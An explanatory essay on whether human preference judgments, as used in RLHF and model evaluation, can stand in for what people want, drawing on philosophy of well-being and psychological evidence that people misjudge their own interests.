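# Whether human preference judgments can stand in for what people want in AI training

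## How human judgments are used to train and test AI systems

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rely in part on people's opinions of the assistants' answers. A rater, who may be a paid annotator, a volunteer or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same request and records which is better, or scores a single answer. Each choice or score is called a preference judgment. Developers use preference judgments in training, to change how a model answers, and in testing, to decide which of two models is better.

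Nobody can directly measure what people want from an assistant, let alone what would be good for them, so developers record which answers people pick. Whether this is a sound substitute is disputed. Some hold that people are the best judges of what they want, so their choices deserve great weight. Others point out that people often misjudge their own interests. One can also argue for deferring to people even when they are mistaken, because the choice is theirs, or for having AI systems follow agreed standards instead of anyone's preferences.

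### From one comparison to a trained model

An AI assistant starts as a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. At that point it can continue almost any text but is not consistently useful. Developers then shape how it answers through further stages of training, called post-training. One of these stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer.

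In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says the practical reason for asking people to compare answers is that judging is far easier than writing. Most people can tell which of two poems is better long before they could write the better one. He adds that developers use preferences where no answer counts as correct. For example, no tone for a letter is correct in the way the answer to a sum is.

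Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter to a landlord who has kept the deposit, and the model drafts two. Letter A is long, warm and confident. Letter B is shorter and tells the tenant to check a legal deadline before sending anything. A rater picks A. Raters usually work from the developer's written instructions. The instructions OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, included pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. The rating form also affects the result. Raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one response, while other forms allow ties. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, so strong and slight preferences for A count the same.

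The developer now fits a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of such comparisons. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(rA - rB))

The probability that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Suppose four raters compare the letters and three choose A. To match that result, the formula must give A a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. The odds equal e^(rA - rB), so the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

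Developers fit the reward model by minimising its average penalty over the recorded comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores the two letters equally, the average penalty over the four verdicts is 0.69. If it scores A 3 points higher, it predicts that 95 raters in 100 will pick A, and the average rises to 0.80 because the one verdict for B incurs a large penalty. The average is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is 1.1 points. Real datasets often contain only one verdict on each pair, so the reward model has to generalise from what raters chose across thousands of different requests.

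In the last step, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't read most of these answers. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters saw. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Either way, a rater's choice of letter A, combined with many other choices, makes the model slightly more likely to write long, warm, confident letters in other conversations.

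### What the score leaves out

The gap of 1.1 does not show why three raters chose A or whether A helped the tenant. One rater may have liked the tone, another may have mistaken length for thoroughness, and the third may not have known that the deadline in letter B was real. The gap would have been the same if all three had spotted a legal error in B. None of them found out whether the tenant got the deposit back.

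According to Lambert, a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste into a single number, along with the effects of the annotator's psychology, culture and the interface they used. The number also hides how the raters differed. Four people who each lean slightly towards A, and might choose B on another day, can produce the same three-to-one split as three who strongly prefer A and one who strongly prefers B.

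The usual warrant for boiling preferences down to one number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, a single utility function can represent them, and choosing rationally amounts to maximising its expected value. The conditions are:

- completeness: the person can compare any two options;
- transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
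- continuity: small changes in the odds of an outcome do not make preferences jump;
- independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options does not reverse their order.

Lambert argues that in RLHF essentially none of this holds. Preferences change during and after labelling, vary with context and framing, and can be cyclic when the answers are complicated, so that a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model can still predict choices fairly well when preferences are unstable, much as a pollster can forecast an election with many wavering voters, but its score can't then be taken as a measure of how much anybody wants the answer.

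A proxy is a measure used in place of something people care about but can't easily measure directly. Rater choices are a proxy for what people want, and RLHF adds another. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices and often grade it by how accurately it does so, though they care about the quality of the final language model. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

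### Thumbs, live tests and leaderboards

Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Each press records a positive or negative rating of one answer, without comparing it to another, and some methods train directly on these ratings. The rater is normally the person who asked the question, which is rarely true when people are paid to compare answers. A tenant who asks for a letter to their landlord, for example, knows how formal they wanted it to be, but they usually rate it before the landlord has replied, and so before they know whether it worked.

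Developers also test versions of a model on live users. Lambert shows an example from ChatGPT in which a user sees answers from two test models side by side and picks one. In another common design, the company randomly assigns users to version 1 or version 2 and compares how the two groups behave, such as how often they come back or how many answers they rate well. This design can measure users' behaviour without anyone stating a preference.

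On Arena, a public leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one or call a tie. Arena also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but to score models rather than individual answers. A model that wins three votes in four against another scores 1.1 points higher. Critics dispute what these votes measure, but Arena has built a business on them. Lambert reports that its annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling comparison tests to companies.

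### How large a part human judgments play in 2026

RLHF is no longer the only method used in post-training. For mathematics and programming, developers can use verifiable rewards, where a program instead of a human rater checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Programs can also generate comparisons. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lower-case letters and once without, then marking the answer that followed the instruction as the preferred one. He reports that in such narrow domains, pairs built this way can work better than pairs that someone has judged for quality. With AI-generated feedback, a model does the rater's job, often by comparing two answers against written principles.

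Developers' current documents show that they still use human judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes post-training as aimed at behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how the model should behave. It also describes paying crowd workers, through outside platforms, for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training section of the next card.

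Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market about Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both its text and its image data. It does not specify whether people or models supplied the preferences, and it confirms that other AI systems, some of them unreleased, generated part of the training data. According to the summary, Anthropic may also train on a user's conversation if the user reports feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise agrees to share their data.

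In a training summary for Gemini, Google (2026) lists human-preference data as part of the post-training set, alongside instruction data and reinforcement learning data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* uses the same wording for an earlier model. In a safety overview of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but "grading" can mean grading by people, models or programs.

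These documents show that two of the largest developers still use human preference judgments, but not what percentage of the training data those judgments make up. Anthropic's summary, for example, puts all of the model's text in a single band of more than 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) and gives no separate figure for preferences. A count would be a limited measure of their influence anyway, because a small set of comparisons can steer a model that learned language from a vast amount of text. Human judgments probably matter most where a program can't check the output, such as in tone, advice, tact, how much to say and when to disagree. In these areas, what people approve of can also most easily differ from what is good for them. Lambert thinks there has been little auditing of whether a finished model reflects what its developer told raters to look for, because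 so much of industrial practice is closed.

### What a person says, chooses and has an interest in

"What people want" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by the philosopher Gabriel (2020), distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system that acts on someone's behalf. Gabriel raises a difficulty for each, and favours values as the target.

| Target | The AI does | A difficulty |
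|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | Literal obedience can miss the point: King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | Intentions can rest on false beliefs or aim at harm |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them or others |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want something harmful |
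| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest without being permissible |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | People hold different moral beliefs, so someone must find fair principles |

The tenant's case shows how much a person's stated wishes, actual choices, informed choices and interests can differ. The tenant says they want a firm letter, but when shown both drafts they choose the warm and confident one. They would have chosen the other if they had known about the deadline. It is in their interest to get the money back, and perhaps also to keep the landlord's goodwill until they find another flat, though they may not have thought about that goodwill at all. In easier cases all four favor the same letter, and it doesn't matter which one the developer measured.

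RLHF is closest to the third target, revealed preferences, but the match is loose. Gabriel means preferences shown by a person's behavior rather than by the opinions they express. A paid rater's click is a kind of choice, but the rater does not send the letter and loses nothing if it fails, so the click is closer to an opinion about what would suit somebody else. Some of Gabriel's objections therefore apply better than others. He mentions addiction, heavy discounting of the future and ignorance as reasons why people choose what harms them. Ignorance clearly applies to a rater comparing two letters about a deposit, while the other two mostly do not.

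His technical objection applies here in full. Any observed behaviour is the best choice under many different reward functions, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named degeneracy. A rater who chose letter A might value warmth or length, or might care only about recovering the deposit and be wrong about the law. To decide among the possible reward functions, a developer must assume something about how rationally raters choose, and the choices alone cannot confirm that assumption. Behaviour also provides evidence only about situations that people encounter, so it is a poor guide to what they want in rare ones such as emergencies, where the stakes may be high.

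Gabriel concludes that satisfying revealed preferences may be "a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy". Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, he adds that preferences adapt, so people who have had few opportunities may come to want little. A system that served their stated and revealed wishes would then hold them to those limited wants. These arguments establish that people's choices can differ systematically from their interests. Only experiments can measure how often this happens when people rate AI answers, and by how much.

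Informed preferences could correct for mistakes in people's actual choices, but nobody can observe what a person would choose if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Someone has to infer this from the choices people actually make, and so has to decide which facts were relevant and which reasoning was poor. Gabriel notes that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. Another option is to train AI to serve people's interests. Gabriel thinks that disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept that it includes health, shelter, education, autonomy and social ties. But an assistant can't determine from such a list which letter to draft for a tenant who cares more about an apology than about the money.

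### Evidence, constituent or authorisation

A preference judgment can stand in for what people want in three distinct ways, and the arguments for and against relying on it are different for each.

A preference judgment may be evidence of a person's interests. If a tenant trying to recover a deposit chooses letter A over another letter, that choice is informative to the extent that the tenant is well placed to know which is better. The choice can be wrong, and better evidence can outweigh it. A record of which letters got deposits back would count for more than the opinion of people who never learned the outcome. Someone who treats judgments as evidence has no reason to follow one they know to be mistaken. They need to establish reliability, meaning that the same rater would give the same verdict again, and validity, meaning that the verdict reflects what it is supposed to measure.

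On another view, a person's preferences are part of what makes something in their interest. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well for a person to the extent that their desires come true. Gabriel attributes a similar assumption to classical economics and finds it dubious. If these philosophers are right, there is no fact about the tenant's good beyond their desires that the choice could get wrong. The recorded choice can still misrepresent those desires if the tenant misreads the letter or clicks in a hurry. Many who hold this view also count only the desires a person would have if informed, in which case the tenant's uninformed click is only evidence of what they would prefer if informed.

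A judgment may instead be an authorisation. A patient's refusal of an operation binds the surgeon, even if the operation would have done the patient good. Similarly, the tenant may send letter A because it is their letter and their deposit. Deference means letting a judgment settle what is done, rather than using it as evidence to inform the decision. An authorisation does not have to be accurate to be binding, but it can be invalid if the wrong person gave it, if they gave it under pressure, or if they did not know what they were agreeing to.

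That last set of conditions matters for RLHF because people other than the user do much of the judging. An annotator who prefers letter A gives evidence, possibly good evidence, about what tenants like to read. But the annotator's liking for the letter is not part of the tenant's well-being, and the annotator has no authority to consent for the tenant. A user who presses thumbs-up on their own letter may be reporting how useful it seems, expressing a desire that it satisfies, and approving it for use, all with one click. The click does not record whether they also approve of the company training its next model to write that way for everyone else.

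## The case that people are the best judges of what they want

One case for relying on people's choices is that they know things about their own situation that the assistant's developer doesn't. A tenant writing to a landlord about money knows how badly relations have soured, how urgently they need the money and whether a stern letter would sound like them.

### Mill's argument from knowledge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that when an adult's conduct affects nobody else, or only others who accept it, society should leave that person free to act and to bear the consequences. One of his reasons is that people care about their own well-being far more than others do, except for those closely attached to them. Another is that even the most ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else" about their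 own feelings and circumstances. Anyone who overrules them has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be false. Mill thinks that even when the presumptions are true, people who see the case only from outside are as likely as not to misapply them.

Mill's claim is comparative, so it requires only that people judge better than whoever would decide for them, not that they be right most of the time. A developer's rule that letters in a dispute should be formal may suit most tenants and still be a mistake for one whose landlord is her uncle. Showing that tenants often choose badly is not enough to refute Mill, because the developer's rule might lead to worse choices.

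Mill limits the argument to people of full age and ordinary understanding. He credits them with knowing their own feelings and circumstances, but a tenant could know these and still be unaware of a legal deadline. He expects other people to supply such facts, and even to press advice on someone who doesn't want it, as long as that person makes the final decision. An assistant that warns the tenant about the deadline and then writes whichever letter they ask for would be acting much as he recommends.

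Mill also considers the awkward objection that experience has long condemned some conduct, such as gambling and drunkenness, so an outsider's general presumption against it seems fairly safe. He replies that society has all of childhood in which to teach people better, and that it can bear the remaining damage for the sake of freedom. That may be a good reply, but it no longer depends on people knowing best. It belongs with the moral case against overriding them, which can hold even when they are wrong.

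Applied to AI, Mill's argument supports letting users correct and direct their own assistants much more strongly than it supports training every assistant on the choices of hired raters. A user who rates an answer to their own question has the knowledge Mill describes. A paid annotator rating the same answer is an outsider in Mill's sense, as is the developer who wrote the annotator's instructions.

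### When a choice is good evidence

Economists face a similar problem when they judge public policies. In cost-benefit analysis they measure how much a policy would benefit people by how much those people would pay for it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, offer a partial defence of this practice. They accept that people sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false, and that people often have aims other than their own benefit. But they argue that economists need only an evidential link between preference and welfare, and that the link holds under two conditions:

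- the people choosing are concerned with their own interests;
- they are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests.

Someone who would pay to protect a canyon they will never visit does not meet the condition about self-interest. Their willingness to pay shows that they value the canyon, but not that protecting it would make their own life better. Someone who buys a worthless remedy for back pain is acting out of self-interest but misjudges what will help them.

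The tenant choosing between two letters clearly meets the condition about self-interest. How well they judge depends on the feature, since they can tell which tone suits the landlord but not which letter protects their legal position. The conditions have to change for a paid annotator, because the letter is not theirs. A natural adaptation is to require that the annotator try to pick what serves the tenant and be good at telling what that is. Careful instructions and fair pay can help with the first requirement, but the annotator may still not know relevant facts, such as that the landlord is the tenant's uncle.

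People with quite different views of well-being can use the evidential account, which is part of its appeal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks knowledge and friendship matter too can both treat a considered choice as evidence of well-being. Gil Hersch (2015) objects that other measures of well-being are also evidence, and that the account gives no reason to trust one over another. It therefore fails when policy-makers most need it, which is when the measures disagree about which policy is better.

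AI developers can face the same difficulty. Suppose users prefer the letters one version of a model writes, but another version's letters recover more deposits. To decide which evidence to trust, the developer has to ask whether the users judged well, which requires some idea of what would serve them apart from their choices. Here the users have mostly supplied that idea themselves by asking for help getting their money back. Hersch's objection is more serious when someone asks whether to leave a job or a marriage, because there is no agreed outcome to check the choice against.

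### The preference-satisfaction theory of well-being

A preference-satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well when a person's desires come true. "Satisfaction" here means that the world turns out as the person prefers, whether or not they feel satisfied. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* contrasts this view with the evidential account. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) quotes an economists' version, on which one policy is better for an individual than another if and only if the individual would choose it given the opportunity. He thinks this is a mistake.

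A preference theory explains why a quiet life can be good for one person and miserable for another without ranking the two lives against a common list. It also fits the thought that something can hardly be good for a person who would not care about it under any circumstances. And it accounts for a case that is a problem for theories based on pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and many people say they would refuse to plug in. They want to write a novel or raise a child, and the machine would give them only the feeling of having done so. A preference theory counts this as a loss because they would not get what they want.

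A standard objection is that satisfying a person's preferences about strangers need not benefit that person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting them to recover. The stranger does recover, long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting. If every satisfied preference makes a person's life better, the recovery improves Parfit's life, which he found implausible. Mark Overvold raised the related problem that if whatever a person prefers on balance is best for them, nobody can knowingly sacrifice their own interests for others.

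Defenders usually reply by counting only preferences about the person's own life, and Overvold himself proposed a restriction of this kind. These preferences are hard to separate from others. Many parents, for example, want their children to flourish more than they want anything for themselves, and that wish is partly about their own lives and partly about their children's. Some defenders would rather drop the restriction and accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit slightly.

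The reply matters for RLHF because an annotator's preference for letter A is a preference about a stranger. On the restricted theory, satisfying it does nothing for the welfare of the annotator or the tenant.

The other standard objection concerns false beliefs. A tenant who thinks there is no deadline prefers letter A, sends it, and loses the deposit. They got the letter they preferred, but they hardly seem better off. Defenders can answer that the tenant wanted letter A only to get the deposit back, so satisfying this preference frustrated a more important one. Chris Heathwood similarly argues that getting what one mistakenly wants can be good in itself but bad overall, because it frustrates other desires. Many defenders appeal instead to informed preferences. Hausman rejects this version too, arguing that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational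 ones.

The appeal to means saves the theory, but it makes a recorded click much weaker evidence of what someone wants. Most people who ask an assistant for something want it for a further purpose, so when they choose between two answers they are mostly guessing which will serve that purpose. Those guesses can be wrong even if well-being consists entirely in satisfied preferences. On this constitutive view, a click deserves most weight when the person wants little beyond the answer itself, as when someone asks for a limerick to amuse themselves. It is hard to see how they could be mistaken in preferring the sillier of two limericks.

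### Goals that are easier to recognise than to specify

Engineers had a more practical reason to ask people for comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, so someone must write a rule for awarding the score, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. Demonstrating the task may not work either if the robot's body is very unlike a human one. But a person can often watch two attempts and tell which is better.

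In their experiments, raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. They could also declare a tie or say that they couldn't tell. A comparison typically took three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward model to the choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming that one answer in ten was random, and trained a program to maximise the predicted reward. Raters made new comparisons as the program's behaviour changed.

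| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the task's true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated robot moving forward on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the behaviour |
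| Staying level with other cars in the driving game Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

For the robotics tasks and the ordinary games, the researchers knew the true score and hid it from the program, so they could use it to check whether the comparisons had taught the right thing. In ordinary Enduro, a program trained on human feedback beat a standard one trained on the game's own score, because raters rewarded progress towards overtaking a car as well as the overtaking itself. The backflip had no score, so the researchers judged for themselves whether the robot was doing one.

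The results are strong evidence that people can convey a goal by recognising it, but the goal was not always the rater's own. For the hopping robot, the researchers instructed contractors in writing to judge clips first by movement to the right and to use height to break ties. The contractors were therefore judging how well each clip met the researchers' goal. For the backflip and the other two new behaviours, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the raters were judging what they themselves wanted, as Mill's argument requires.

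Raters can also recognise only what they can see. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching the clips cannot see torque directly. That does no harm in a simulation, but with a real machine, raters could prefer a movement that was wearing out its motors. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the program learned Pong only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

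The same method later proved commercially valuable for text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had had no post-training. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine outputs, and the researchers used the answers and rankings to train InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT's output 85 per cent of the time (±3 points). Giving GPT-3 worked examples in its prompt reduced that to 71 per cent (±4 points). A separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

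People preferred the tuned outputs even when the untuned model was a hundred times larger. Training on the written examples had already improved the ratings, so only part of the gain came from comparisons. InstructGPT also made things up less often in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, doing so in 21 per cent of outputs, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter version that raters preferred to the largest GPT-3 was slightly less truthful on the TruthfulQA test than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size.

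Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether the outputs served the people who had asked for them. The raters were other people, and the researchers acknowledge that a rater might misread a user's intent. The researchers first asked raters to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Raters instead recorded more visible features, such as violent content or language unsuitable for a customer assistant. The customers who sent the requests might not have been good judges of the end users' interests either. A company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, as the researchers point out, and its users may not want that.

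To bring raters closer to the user, the instructions for the final evaluation told them to consider, in borderline cases, which output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the same task. A conscientious rater can imagine being a tenant whose deposit was withheld, but still has to guess at the feelings and circumstances that, in Mill's view, make the tenant the better judge.

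## The case that people often misjudge their own interests

People can know their own feelings better than anyone else does and still misjudge their own interests. Psychologists and economists have found that people misremember what an experience was like, mispredict how an event will make them feel, fail to do what they planned, and stop wanting things they have no chance of getting. They make these errors in decisions about their own lives, where Mill expected them to judge best. A helper would need different knowledge to correct each error.

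### Choosing by a mistaken memory

People usually decide whether to repeat an experience by remembering how it went last time. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested how good a guide memory is. They had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree. The end still hurt, though less for most students. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

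The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus half a minute more, yet 22 of the 32 chose to repeat it. In a second run of the experiment, 24 of 37 did. The researchers attribute this to people judging a past episode mostly by its worst and last moments and largely ignoring its length. The individual results fit this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly eased during the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

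Kahneman and colleagues think choosing the long trial was a mistake, though a student might have had a good reason to prefer a gentler ending. No student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and most wrongly said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. The researchers also doubted that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water, although they did not test this. The samples were small and the stakes trivial, but two of the researchers had found the same neglect of duration in patients having colonoscopies, which lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

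To correct this error, a helper would need a record of how the experience felt at the time, because people asked afterwards would report the faulty memory. The helper would also have to decide whether the experience or the memory matters more. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who could add a few minutes of milder pain to a procedure so that patients remember it more kindly. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but most who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. The researchers leave open which preference the doctor should follow.

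### Predicting feelings badly

Decisions about jobs, marriages and moves depend partly on how people expect to feel afterwards. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared such forecasts with reports of general happiness, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a breakup predicted how they would feel two months after one, and the researchers compared their answers with those of students who had been through one. They also compared the forecasts of assistant professors awaiting a decision on tenure (a permanent post) with the reports of former assistant professors who had already received their decision. In a third study, they questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in 1994 and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later.

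| Event | Average forecast | Average reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup, two months on | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| New relationship, within about six months | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Failing to get tenure, first five years | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Failing to get tenure, years six to ten | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Getting tenure, first five years | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Preferred candidate loses, one month on | 4.1 | 5.3 |

People expected bad events to hurt for much longer than they did. They were considerably better at predicting the effects of good events, and the professors' forecasts for the more distant future were about right. So the results do not show that people have no idea what will make them happy.

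Gilbert and colleagues' main explanation is that people do not foresee how effectively they will rationalise a disappointment. A month after the election, voters on the losing side thought better of the winner, George W. Bush, than they had expected to, although he had not yet taken office. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe another cause, focalism, in which people imagining a future event focus on it and forget what else will be going on.

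The breakup and tenure studies are limited because they compared one group's forecasts with another group's reported happiness, and the people who dread a breakup most may be the ones who avoid it. Only seven of the former professors had missed tenure within the previous five years. The forecasters also had the bad event in mind when they answered, while the people reporting their happiness may not have been thinking about it. Gilbert and colleagues regard this difference as part of the error rather than a flaw in the design, but they also ran three laboratory studies of reactions to unpleasant events, in which people again overestimated how long they would feel bad.

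A helper would need reports from similar people who had already been through the event, and would need to know in which direction the forecast was likely to be wrong, which is not always obvious. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists, among other biases, a tendency to expect stronger feelings than people go on to have and a belief that feelings will be weaker in the future than they are now. The helper would also need to know whether the person was aiming at happiness. An assistant professor may want tenure so that she can finish a book, and a better forecast of her mood would not affect that reason.

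### Failing to follow one's own plans

People can also know what they want and still do something else. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a self-control problem as consuming more today than you would have chosen for yourself in advance. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The app also let a randomly chosen group set their own daily time limits. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not immediately override it.

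Participants received no payment for setting limits, but 78 per cent set ones that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Access to the limit-setting feature cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests they expected to be tempted.

In a separate part of the experiment, participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and between three and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Using social media therefore seems to increase the desire to use it later. Using an economic model that combines this habit with the self-control problem, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would have spent 31 per cent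 less time on the apps if they had no trouble with self-control. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 22 minutes was measured directly.

Overuse also varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22 per cent of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. The researchers also point out that people can use social media more than they would like and still get a lot from it, so overuse does not mean that it makes them worse off overall. The time limits had no statistically significant effect on participants' overall well-being.

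A helper would therefore need to know how much each person would have chosen in advance, because a single limit for everyone would be pointless for some and far too loose for others. Participants in this experiment supplied that number themselves, but the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their stated ideal. The researchers expect the feature would have had less effect without this guidance.

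### Wanting less because less is on offer

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has changed to fit what a person can get. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, keeping the fox from the grapes doesn't make him worse off, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so Elster thinks his indifference can't justify keeping them from him.

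Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes women whose expectations had shrunk. Jayamma worked at an Indian brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. She did not complain or protest, because she thought this was how things were. In a desert village in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said they were cleaner.

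The economist Amartya Sen, whose work on adaptation Gabriel draws on, pointed to a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although Sen had good reason to think the widows were more deprived. The survey covered people's views of their health rather than their wants, so it is indirect evidence. Nussbaum's cases are more direct, but they are interviews without a comparison group. The evidence for adaptation is more anecdotal than that for the other errors, though people may lose far more by it.

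Adaptation is not always a mistake. Nussbaum notes that children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off for it, and that most people who dream of being great opera singers or basketball players settle for what they can manage. She thinks Elster condemns adaptive preferences too broadly. Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster defines these preferences only by how they form, without reference to any objective idea of well-being. That makes it hard for him to distinguish the village women from the would-be opera singer. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences entirely.

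So a helper would have to know how the preference arose, whether the option could realistically be made available, and whether it was worth wanting. People who have lived both ways can help somewhat with the last question. The village women were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. Kahneman's students had also tried both options, and they chose the worse one. But they were relying on their memory of a brief episode that was over, while the women were still living with the changes.

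### What a person would want if informed and rational

Defenders of preference theories can account for all these errors by counting only informed preferences. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the "manifest" preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" ones. A person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

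The philosopher Peter Railton gave the idea a more careful form in the 1980s. A fully informed person would no longer want some things that are good for an uninformed one, such as a guidebook to an unfamiliar city. Railton therefore asks what the informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill because he is dehydrated, but he doesn't realise this. He craves milk, which would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him whatever he craves.

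The account is plausible for Lonnie and for the tenant who does not know about a legal deadline, because each already has a goal and lacks one plain fact relevant to it. It is harder to apply when someone is choosing between whole ways of life. To compare life as a nun with life as a jazz musician, the informed self would presumably have to know what each is like from the inside. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that such theories fail in cases like this.

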